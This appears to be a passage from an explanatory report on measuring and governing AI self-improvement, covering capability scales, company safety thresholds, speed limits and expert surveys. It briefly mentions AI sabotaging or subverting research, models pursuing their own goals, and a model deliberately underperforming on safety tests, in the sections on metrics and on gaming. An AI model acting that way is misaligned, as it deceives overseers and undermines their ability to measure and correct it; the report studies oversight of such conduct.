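The agents failed on research judgement. Their first hypotheses were similar to the original authors' hypotheses, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on a method after 5. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

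Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. But a repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, and METR's November tests had pointed to the same weakness in newer models.

It is less clear how much these weaknesses would slow AI progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. In that case, AI could speed up most of the work even if it lacked good research judgement. But the time people still spent choosing research directions would eventually limit the speed-up,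 unless AI also learned to choose well.

### Data that would settle more of it

Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for three kinds of data above all: how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The ideal study would give teams random amounts of staff and computing power, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling one alone would add little progress, the other is a bottleneck.

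Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics.

| Source of data | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams; how often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; the yearly fall in computation needed for a given performance |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI's usefulness; AI's role in high-stakes decisions |
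| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work, by level of oversight; attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | Number and performance of researchers; uses of computing power; computing's share of research spending; actions AI may take without approval |

Most of these metrics show how much of the research AI does or how well people oversee it. The fall in computation needed to reach a given performance measures progress directly, but it doesn't show whether AI caused that progress. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI took a larger part in important decisions while defects in its work became more common, people would need to check more of that work. Companies could report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

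*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish several figures of this kind, but that neither has proposed a value at which it would limit automation. Chan and his co-authors do not propose one either.

Another October paper, *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), offers a criterion closer to the loop. It defines a positive "recursive gain" as occurring when an AI system helps to build a successor that is better at finding the next improvement. The successor must either need less work for a gain of similar size or get a bigger gain from the same resources. Suppose one model needs 100 hours of computing to find a 1 percent saving in training cost. If its successor finds the next 1 percent in 80 hours, the gain is positive. If the successor needs 120 hours but the company runs twice as many copies, the company gets the saving sooner,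 even though each improvement has become harder to find.

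## Why do scales of AI capability leave it out?

None of the best-known scales of AI progress has a stage for the singularity. Most staged scales grade one system at a time, usually by comparing it with people, whereas measuring a "recursive gain" requires comparing an AI system with its successor. Some of the researchers who created these scales discuss runaway growth in other papers, and one group defines self-improving AI in the same paper as its scale, so disbelief in the singularity does not explain the omission.

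### How the main scales grade AI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. It defines performance by comparison with people who have the relevant skill.

| Level | Performance required | Specialised systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
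| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

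A general system must meet the standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1 and found no general system at a higher level. A general system at Level 5 would be a superintelligence. They did not specify which tasks to use or what share of them a system must pass, so two judges could place the same system at different levels. They last revised the paper in September 2025.

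DeepMind's next framework, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and has no levels. Testers would give the same tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then work out what percentage of the people the system outperformed in each faculty. This would produce a profile of ten figures, and the strongest one the paper describes puts a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties.

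Many of the tests for this framework did not exist when it came out, especially tests of learning, attention and metacognition (the ability to monitor one's own thinking). *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) launched a public competition to build the missing tests.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives each system a single score based on ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth 10 percent. A score of 100 percent means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. People can grade a system by hand from the task descriptions, so different graders may reach different totals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of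 AGI definitions, treats it as an open question whether test items designed for people measure the same thing in machines.

Bloomberg made OpenAI's five-level scale public in July 2024. The levels were chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as people, agents that can act for a user over several days, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI told its staff that it was at the first level and close to the second. The reported descriptions included no tests that an outsider could run. OpenAI's later public goals, the research intern it announced in September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, concern AI research directly, but they are dated targets for one kind of work rather than a general scale.

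The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators on 3 June 2025, according to OECD's *From PISA to AI*. More than 50 experts worked on them over five years. They cover nine human abilities, from language to the manipulation of objects, each with its own five-level scale. Each level describes what AI can do "accurately and consistently", with the hardest abilities for AI near the top. A technical volume later that year set out the method and responded to early criticism. Bortolaso's (2025) summary of that volume, *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, lists ten indicators, including consciousness, and says the levels run from basic to "human-equivalent and beyond".

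### What the authors say about runaway growth

| Scale | Highest stage | Mention of self-improvement or the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Better than all humans | Self-improvement once, as a feared risk; "singularity" only in a book title |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework | No named stage | None in the main text |
| A Definition of AGI | A well-educated adult | Defines "Recursive AI" separately from the score |
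| OpenAI's five levels | The work of an organisation | None in the reported descriptions |
| OECD indicators | Human-equivalent and beyond | None in the abstract |

Only Hendrycks and colleagues come close to explaining the omission. They define Recursive AI as AI that can do all AI research and development by itself and produce markedly more advanced systems. They list it with other strategically important kinds of AI, such as AI that can engineer a pandemic, and write that some of these could arrive before or after AGI. If self-improvement can come before or after human-level ability, it has no fixed place on a scale that measures progress towards that ability. This fits Chalmers's point that one self-reinforcing ability could be enough for an intelligence explosion.

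Morris and colleagues give no reason for leaving out the singularity. They write that progress from one level to the next may be "nonlinear", and that AI able to learn new skills could reach the next level sooner. They also warn that progress might outpace regulation and diplomacy, but they propose no way to measure its speed.

Two of their six design rules suggest why. One is to grade what a system can do, not how it does it. Testers could still include self-improvement among the tasks under this rule, because designing a better AI is something a system can do. The other rule is to grade a system's potential, not its use in the world. This excludes more, because a feedback loop exists only while someone is running it. A test could show that an AI can design its successor, but an intelligence explosion requires developers to actually build a series of successors.

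The omission does not mean that DeepMind's researchers consider a runaway impossible. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, who helped write both of the company's frameworks, also helped write *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a longer report with a passage headed "Is the Singularity near?" The report explains that self-improvement could in principle make growth infinite at a finite date, but that obstacles usually slow real systems long before then, and nobody knows when they would slow automated AI research. It recommends tracking quantitative signs of research automation and recursive improvement. Legg and Dafoe have therefore covered capability levels and growth in separate papers.

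### The same level at different speeds

A capability level describes a system on the day someone tests it. A single test cannot measure growth towards a singularity, because that growth occurs across a series of systems.

Suppose two developers, North and South, reach Level 4 in the same month. On some shared measure of capability, Level 4 starts at 100 and Level 5 at 1,600. North's capability doubles every 12 months. South's first doubling also takes 12 months, but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of 1.5 months.

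| Month | North's capability | North's level | South's capability | South's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4 | 100 | 4 |
| 12 | 200 | 4 | 200 | 4 |
| 18 | 283 | 4 | 400 | 4 |
| 21 | 336 | 4 | 800 | 4 |
| 22.5 | 367 | 4 | 1,600 | 5 |
| 48 | 1,600 | 5 | 210 million | 5 |

An inspector who visited in month 21 would put both developers at Level 4, and could not tell them apart by when they reached it, because they reached it at the same time. But North needs another 27 months to reach Level 5, while South needs about six weeks. By month 48 both are at Level 5, although South's capability is about 131,000 times North's.

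The inspector could have spotted the difference in month 18 by asking how long each doubling took. South's second doubling had just finished after six months, while North was halfway through a second doubling that would take a year. Answering this question requires a measure with finer steps than the levels.

The dates when a developer passes several levels give only a rough idea of how fast it is improving, because some levels are wider than others. If skill among adults follows a bell curve, Level 2 covers about 1.28 standard deviations and Level 3 about 1.05. A developer that improved at a steady rate would spend 18 percent less time in Level 3 than in Level 2, so it would seem to be accelerating.

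Some scales measure how quickly a system works. Hendrycks and colleagues give 10 percent of their score to how quickly a system performs simple tasks, such as reading or arithmetic. Burnell and colleagues recommend recording response times alongside the ten faculties. A system that answers quickly might shorten the feedback loop if its developer uses it for research, but response time alone does not show how long the developer will take to produce a better system.

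Levels also leave out cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, if recent trends continue, the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, or about a millionfold in ten years. A Level 4 system that cost a millionth as much to run would still be Level 4, but the same budget would run a million times as many copies. In the growth models described earlier, more AI researchers can drive an explosion even if no individual researcher becomes more intelligent, so an explosion could begin without any change of level.

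### Above the best human

A scale based on human percentiles cannot show further progress once a system outperforms everyone, and it becomes less informative even before then. Suppose a system starts at the human median, and its yearly gain doubles each year, from half a standard deviation to one, two and then four. If human ability follows a bell curve, the system's percentile changes as follows.

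| Year | Standard deviations above the median | Human percentile | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | |
| 1 | 0.5 | 69 | 19 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 93 | 24 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 99.98 | 7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | Almost exactly 100 | 0.02 |

The system improves faster every year, but on the percentile scale it seems to be levelling off.

Judges would also find it hard to tell when a system had passed the best human. In year 3, the system would probably outperform everyone in a sample of a thousand people, but about 230 people in a sample of a million would still do better. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample for every faculty, a somewhat stronger test than the 99th percentile. They note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate because the result can depend on one unusual person.

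The "superhuman" level includes systems of very different strength. Morris and colleagues put both AlphaZero and Stockfish there, although AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish and lost 6 in a thousand-game chess match that DeepMind reported in 2018. Elo ratings can measure this gap because they can be calculated from games between programs, without a human of comparable strength.

The score in "A Definition of AGI" has a lower ceiling. GPT-5 already had the full 10 percent for mathematics in 2025, so no later model can score higher in mathematics, however much better it is. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately chose to measure abilities that well-educated people often have, not the combined expertise of all such people. Their score therefore measures progress toward that standard but not beyond it.

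Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as the median person. They suggest calling a system superintelligent if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and does so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Otherwise, better tools could keep raising the standard, and in the extreme case the experts could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them.

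This definition sets the standard, but nobody could run the test as described, so a judge would have to estimate what the experts would have achieved. Genewein and colleagues recognise that another level could fit between AGI and superintelligence, for systems that match experts across many fields without surpassing them, but they left it out because their report did not need it.

The Legg–Hutter score measures capability without referring to people. It averages an agent's performance across every task that a computer could in principle set, giving more weight to simpler tasks. The scale runs from very weak systems to AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score but that no real computer could run exactly. Because the scale has a maximum, no score can become infinite, however fast AI improves.

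A scale whose highest level is human performance can't measure progress beyond that level, but this limit comes from the choice of reference point. Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon have no fixed ceiling, so with hard enough tests they could still detect a change in the pace of progress after AI had overtaken people.

### Checking a system with today's tasks

Governments and companies need to know what present systems can do. OECD researchers designed their indicators to be understandable and relevant to policy, mainly to help policymakers understand AI's effects on education, work, public affairs and private life. They also mention that the EU's AI Act requires regular monitoring of AI capabilities. Jack Clark suggested in his newsletter, Import AI (2023), that people who needed to define AGI in policy could point to DeepMind's levels, because the levels compare AI with human performance,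 which is measurable.

A description of the writing that AI can do reliably is more useful to a labour ministry than a theory of infinite growth. But the ministry may also need to know how fast AI is improving. A four-year training course for jobs that AI cannot do now is useful only if AI still cannot do them when the students graduate.

The need for practical tests does not fully explain why these scales leave out self-improvement. Morris and colleagues published their levels without a benchmark and called for a "living benchmark" to which people would keep adding tasks. Their top level might include abilities no human has, such as communicating with animals or decoding thoughts from brain signals. They included that level even though nobody had agreed on how to test it.

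Parts of the self-improvement loop have become easier to check since 2023, when there was little AI-led research to measure. By 2026, both companies and outside researchers were measuring it. A new scale could include an AI's ability to carry out a specified research project, and its designers could report separately how long each new generation took to build. A lack of suitable tasks therefore explains the omission better for the 2023 scales than it would for a new one.

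### Scales that include self-improvement

A few less prominent scales do include it. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) defines three levels. Systems at the second can replace people in many tasks, but people still have to help create them. Systems at the third, "Ultimate AGI", can "fully self-evolve without any human intervention" towards a goal, even a vague one. This is close to the strictest definition of recursive self-improvement. But the level is high and abstract and requires no particular rate of improvement, and the paper offers its definitions only as theoretical guidelines.

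*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical conditions. Its name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by their energy use. The scale has five levels, from AAI-0 to AAI-4, and uses κ for the capability a system gains per unit of resources. To reach AAI-2, "Self-Improving AI", a system must keep κ above zero for at least seven consecutive days in at least one field, and its changes must be open to audit. At AAI-3, "Baby AGI", κ must reach a minimum in several fields. The auditors publish that minimum before they begin.

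*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), which also uses levels with the prefix AAI, places self-improvement later than the Kardashev-style scale does. A system reaches AAI-4, labelled "AGI", when it improves itself autonomously and keeps doing so across many kinds of test. Part of the difference is breadth, since one field is enough for AAI-2 on the Kardashev-style scale. But the different placements also show how hard it is to give self-improvement a fixed position. "A Definition of AGI" avoids this difficulty by keeping Recursive AI outside its score.

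Neither condition on κ requires runaway growth. Suppose a system uses the same resources each week and raises its score by 8 points in the first week, 4 in the second, 2 in the third, and so on. Its κ is always above zero, but it never gains more than 16 points. If κ instead stays at exactly the published minimum, the score rises by the same amount every week. To detect acceleration, auditors would need to check whether κ had risen since the previous audit. They would also need to record how long each round of improvement took, because κ measures gains per unit of resources, and a developer can spend the same resources in a year or a week.

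## How do safety rules deal with runaway improvement?

Most capability scales leave out acceleration, but the leading AI companies include it in their safety policies, which are published commitments about what a company will do if its models become dangerous in certain ways. Some thresholds in these policies concern AI that can do AI research by itself, and others concern AI that has already measurably sped up AI progress. Either could be an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

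OpenAI described the feedback loop in the first version of its policy in 2023. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's warning that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

### OpenAI's thresholds

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI includes a capability only if it can be measured and could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first version treated self-improvement as part of a broader category, model autonomy. OpenAI separated it because a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities" might do irreversible harm.

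| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" | The model can fully automate AI research |
| Evidence | Its effect on researchers' work | Either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a generation of progress in a fifth of the usual time, "sustainably for several months" |
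| Baseline | The same researchers in 2024 | The pace of progress in 2024 |
| Consequence | Stronger security | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that are good enough |

An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether a model has crossed a threshold and what safeguards it needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

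OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, "sped up to just 4 weeks". This implies that the step originally took about 20 weeks, which is roughly the time between the full releases of o1 in December 2024 and o3 in April 2025. But OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024 and announced o3 that December, only 14 weeks later. A fifth of 14 weeks is less than three weeks, so a company that counted from preview to announcement would have to move faster to cross the threshold than one that counted from release to release.

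OpenAI may soon change these rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI was still using the framework to classify its Astra model.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU

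The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had both kinds of threshold. Anthropic has since replaced its version.

| Developer | Ability to do the research | Measured speed-up | Baseline for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A superhuman research scientist | Five times faster, for several months | 2024 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Two years of progress in one year | Early 2018 to early 2024 |
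| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Substantially faster progress | Historical rates |

Anthropic measured progress by effective training computation, which combines the amount of computation used with the efficiency of the algorithms. It estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress in one year would mean an increase of about a thousandfold. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could act on a projected speed-up as well as an observed one.

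Crossing these thresholds mainly committed both companies to protecting their models better against theft. If a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic also had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the capabilities that developers should consider when they look for systemic risks. It sets no threshold for either, so a developer can follow the code without saying how much acceleration would be too much.

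### Before or after the speed-up

OpenAI uses two kinds of evidence for its Critical threshold, a leading indicator and a lagging one. The leading indicator shows that an AI system could do the research. It can give a warning before progress accelerates, but the warning may be false, since a shortage of chips or slow training runs could prevent any large speed-up. The lagging indicator shows that progress has accelerated, so it can confirm that the feedback is strong, but only after some of the extra progress has happened.

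Either indicator is enough to cross OpenAI's threshold, so the delay in the second matters only if the first has not been met. That could easily happen, because thousands of agents with ordinary research ability might together speed up progress fivefold even if none of them was a superhuman scientist.

A critic argues in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* that both indicators respond too late. If "several months" means six, a fivefold speed-up would bring two and a half years of progress at the old pace before OpenAI had to act. The total would be higher if the speed kept rising during those six months, as the critic expects.

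Regular testing can also fail to keep up. Suppose AI normally reaches a new stage of capability every 12 months and a company tests its models every 3 months, or four times per stage. If progress becomes ten times faster just after a test, new stages arrive every 1.2 months, more often than the company tests.

| Months since the speed-up | Stages passed at the old pace | Stages passed at ten times the pace |
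|---|---|---|
| 3 (first test) | 0 | 2 |
| 6 (second test) | 0 | 5 |
| 9 (third test) | 0 | 7 |
| 12 (fourth test) | 1 | 10 |

At the first test, the model is two stages ahead of the last one tested. If the rules require six months of sustained speed-up, the company confirms the acceleration after five stages. To keep testing four times per stage, it would have to test about every nine days.

It would help if companies tested whenever an easy-to-run automatic measure of capability had risen by a fixed amount, instead of on set dates. But people would still need time to interpret the results. By 18 August 2026, OpenAI had determined that Astra might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it confirmed this on 1 September. If AI were improving ten times faster, it would make as much progress in those two weeks as it ordinarily makes in 20.

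A lower threshold would trigger a response sooner. The critic contrasts OpenAI's fivefold threshold with Anthropic's twofold one. Six months at double speed brings only a year of progress, but a twofold change is harder to detect. The critic cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the efficiency of pretraining algorithms doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months. The upper end of that range is about three times the lower end, so a doubling of the pace could easily go undetected. The critic thinks a fivefold speed-up might go undetected too. This is less likely if the estimate covers years of data but quite possible if it covers only a few months.

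### What companies have decided

In assessments published up to early 2026, developers rated their models below the self-improvement thresholds. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither of its two thresholds. In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex below its High threshold. That month, Anthropic concluded, partly from a survey of its own staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher.

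On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a model as Critical for the first time, for cyberattacks rather than self-improvement. OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The framework's wording on halting development of Critical models is the same for both categories, but OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards and went ahead with a release of Astra. Reaching a Critical threshold therefore may not delay a model for long if OpenAI decides that it has suitable protections.

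OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is harder to apply. It compares researchers with themselves in 2024, but many have joined since then, and few of the others would now work without AI long enough for a fair comparison. The threshold also includes no figure for how much an assistant helps. If a good one roughly doubled what a researcher could do, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would be well above the threshold, while the gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey would be at or below it. Neither survey covered OpenAI's researchers, but the difference shows that the missing figure could determine whether a reported gain meets the threshold.

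OpenAI also makes these judgements itself. The critic points out that GPT-5.5's system card, the safety report published with the model, named outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. An outside evaluator would need the company's research records as well as the model, because the threshold depends on what the model does for OpenAI's researchers.

The critic's simpler rule is to stop when METR's 50 percent time horizon passes two months of human work, with an independent body making the decision. A good researcher needs roughly two months to produce a paper that a leading AI conference would accept. The critic hoped this rule would leave about two years to prepare. By November 2026 models could finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach two months in about 11 months.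 The rule is easier to check than OpenAI's, but METR would need enough two-month tasks. A model could also reach the threshold on tasks with clear scoring while still being poor at choosing what to research.

OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first assess that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must publicly announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. This makes being the only careful company less of a disadvantage, but it means that the least careful company could affect what the others require.

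### A warning from 22 researchers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, asks governments to act before companies reach such thresholds. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*.

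Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress in months or less. They focus on software because developers can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas new chip factories take years to build.

The paper reports "tentative extrapolations" that AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These are based mainly on METR's time horizon, which had been doubling about every three months since 2024. At the pace of METR's November figures, it would reach about nine months of work by mid-2028. But real projects also need research judgement, which models have so far lacked.

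Chan and colleagues then estimate what might happen once AI does all the research. They use the earlier growth equation with AI labour and averages from three areas of AI research: λ = 1.40, which reflects the benefit of extra researchers, and β = 1.01, which reflects the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The percentage growth rate of A, the quality of AI software, is then proportional to A^0.39. Each time A doubles, its growth rate rises by 31 percent, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

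A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in Jones's original model, it can at most double the pace. If λ were 1 and the returns ratio r stayed at about 1.39, β would be 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would still happen, but later, after about 23 months.

Uncertainty about r matters more. The central estimates for the three areas range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. With an r below 1, progress would gradually slow even after full automation. As with Eth and Davidson's estimate, growing computing power may account for some past progress, in which case the true r would be lower. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining, so it could also be higher. The 17-month calculation ignores shortages of chips and data.

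### Reporting

Chan and colleagues want companies to report standard figures to governments and independent auditors. These include the figures that Cunningham and colleagues ask for, on research spending, algorithmic progress and AI's share of the advances. Companies would also report incidents and explain how they supervise AI in important research decisions.

They find that existing mandatory rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or do not specify which indicators to report, citing laws in California and New York and the EU code. A company can use a new model for its own research before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, so a rule that applies only at release would miss part of the feedback loop.

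Inspectors could help fill the gap. The paper suggests that outside evaluators could test models before companies use them internally, or work inside the companies, as US nuclear inspectors do at power plants. An inspector who sees daily research records wouldn't have to wait for a quarterly report, but someone would still have to decide which changes are serious.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers. Almost all of them favoured measures to make companies more transparent, but they were divided over regulatory red lines (fixed limits).

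### Speed limits

Chan and colleagues also suggest limits on how much capability may increase in a given period. In their summary for GovAI, a research institute, they call this a "speed limit on capabilities growth". They propose no number and acknowledge that an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely enough to detect. Ord lists several possible restrictions, including monthly speed limits, compulsory pauses at chosen capability levels and bans on some methods of self-improvement.

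A monthly limit would be hard to enforce with present measures. The best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 14 points a year, and the margin of error on a single score spans five or six points, or about five months of progress. A yearly limit is more practical. Suppose a rule allowed a rise of 28 points in a calendar year, twice the present rate. If progress became ten times faster on 1 January, a developer would reach the limit in about ten weeks. If it became five times faster, that would take almost five months.

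A limit on the total gain has an advantage over a threshold that requires a sustained speed-up, because it takes effect sooner when progress is faster. OpenAI's lagging indicator takes several months to confirm a speed-up, whether progress is five or fifty times faster, so a bigger speed-up brings more progress before the company must act. Such a limit would work only if developers tested their internal models often, and a single new model could still jump far beyond it before anyone had tested the model.

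Ord proposes that companies report generation times, which requires no capability scale, but short generations are not necessarily dangerous. A company might update a model every week with tiny gains, while another spent a year on a much larger improvement. Regulators would need to know the size of each gain as well as the time it took.

A minimum generation time could go further and rule out singular growth, but it would not limit how much each generation improved.

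### Gaming, attribution and cost

Companies could manipulate several of these measures. A company could call a new generation an update to avoid a required minimum time between generations, or withhold a model's best results to stay under a limit on benchmark scores. A regulator could make such relabeling harder by defining a generation as the time from one model's first use in research to its successor's.

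OpenAI's framework also covers the possibility that a model deliberately performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use. In that case, OpenAI would try to draw out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper estimate of it. This protects against missing a dangerous capability, but an estimate that is much too high can trigger safeguards too early.

It is also hard to show that AI caused a speed-up. OpenAI's lagging indicator requires the model to cause the improvement. If the company bought twice as many chips and hired more researchers in the same year, it could reasonably dispute how much of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic's measure was effective training computation, which rises when a company builds larger data centres, so it could accelerate dramatically even if AI had contributed little to the research.

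A company could estimate how much AI contributes by taking a new model away from some teams for a few weeks and comparing their progress with that of the others. This would delay the teams without it. The results might also come too late, since many research projects take longer than a few weeks to show whether they have worked.

A regulator may not always need to establish what caused a speed-up in AI progress. If the concern is that society has too little time to adapt, a fivefold speed-up from new chips could be as dangerous as one from AI agents doing research. The cause still matters for choosing a response, because a rule that stops AI agents from doing research would do little to slow progress that came from larger data centres.

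Limits also have drawbacks. Chan and colleagues expect rapid progress to bring medical cures and other benefits sooner, so slowing progress would delay those benefits. They also warn that a government could abuse a badly designed limit to slow every company except one it favoured. A published formula that applied equally to all leading developers would make such favouritism easier to spot, but companies would also know exactly which number to keep low to avoid the limit.

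## How do forecasters ask about it?

Forecasters need testable milestones as much as regulators do, because nobody can score a forecast until someone decides whether the event happened. There is no agreed judge of whether the singularity has happened, so most forecasters ask about something easier to check, such as human-level AI or the automation of AI research.

### One forecast, two scores

The Brier score is a common way to mark forecasts of events that either happen or don't:

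score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that is certain and wrong scores 1. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gave a 5 percent chance to "the singularity by the end of 2026". Her score would depend on who judged the outcome, even though the year and the AI systems were the same. Musk declared in July that the singularity had begun, so with him as judge she would score (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. Russell said it had not arrived, so with him as judge she would get a nearly perfect 0.05² = 0.0025.

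If she knew that a coin toss would choose between these two judges, her best answer would be 50 percent, whatever she believed about AI.

### Three survey questions

The research project AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents. Some of them answered one randomly chosen question out of three about an intelligence explosion. Two of the three questions start from "high-level machine intelligence", which means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

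| Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If AI does "nearly all research and development", could feedback make technological progress over ten times faster in less than five years? Is this argument "broadly correct"? | 299 | Likely: 29%; about even: 24%; unlikely: 47% |
| After high-level machine intelligence, will global technological improvement "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)"? | 298 | Median of 20% within two years, 80% within thirty |
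| After high-level machine intelligence, will machines become "vastly better than humans at all professions"? | 282 | Median of 10% within two years, 60% within thirty |

The question about the argument can never be scored because it is about whether feedback "could" have a certain effect, and the argument would not be proved wrong if no explosion happened. The other two questions are about events, but a judge would still need a way to measure global technological improvement, and the "e.g." makes it unclear whether an eightfold increase would count.

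Opinion on the argument has hardly changed, even though researchers have come to expect human-level AI much sooner. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, 29 percent also thought the argument likely to be correct, and the medians for a dramatic speed-up were again 20 and 80 percent. Over the next seven years, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving moved from 2061 to 2047.

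AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 50 percent date had moved again, to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers who were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation gave a date of 2098. The 56-year gap may seem surprising, since occupations consist of tasks, and AI Impacts could not fully explain it.

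Only 10 percent of those invited to the 2024 survey replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) checked the 2023 survey for bias in who took part and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. The check did not cover people who were never invited. Leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to compile its invitation list, so the survey probably includes too few of the researchers who work with the most capable systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in the other direction, since people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work in the field.

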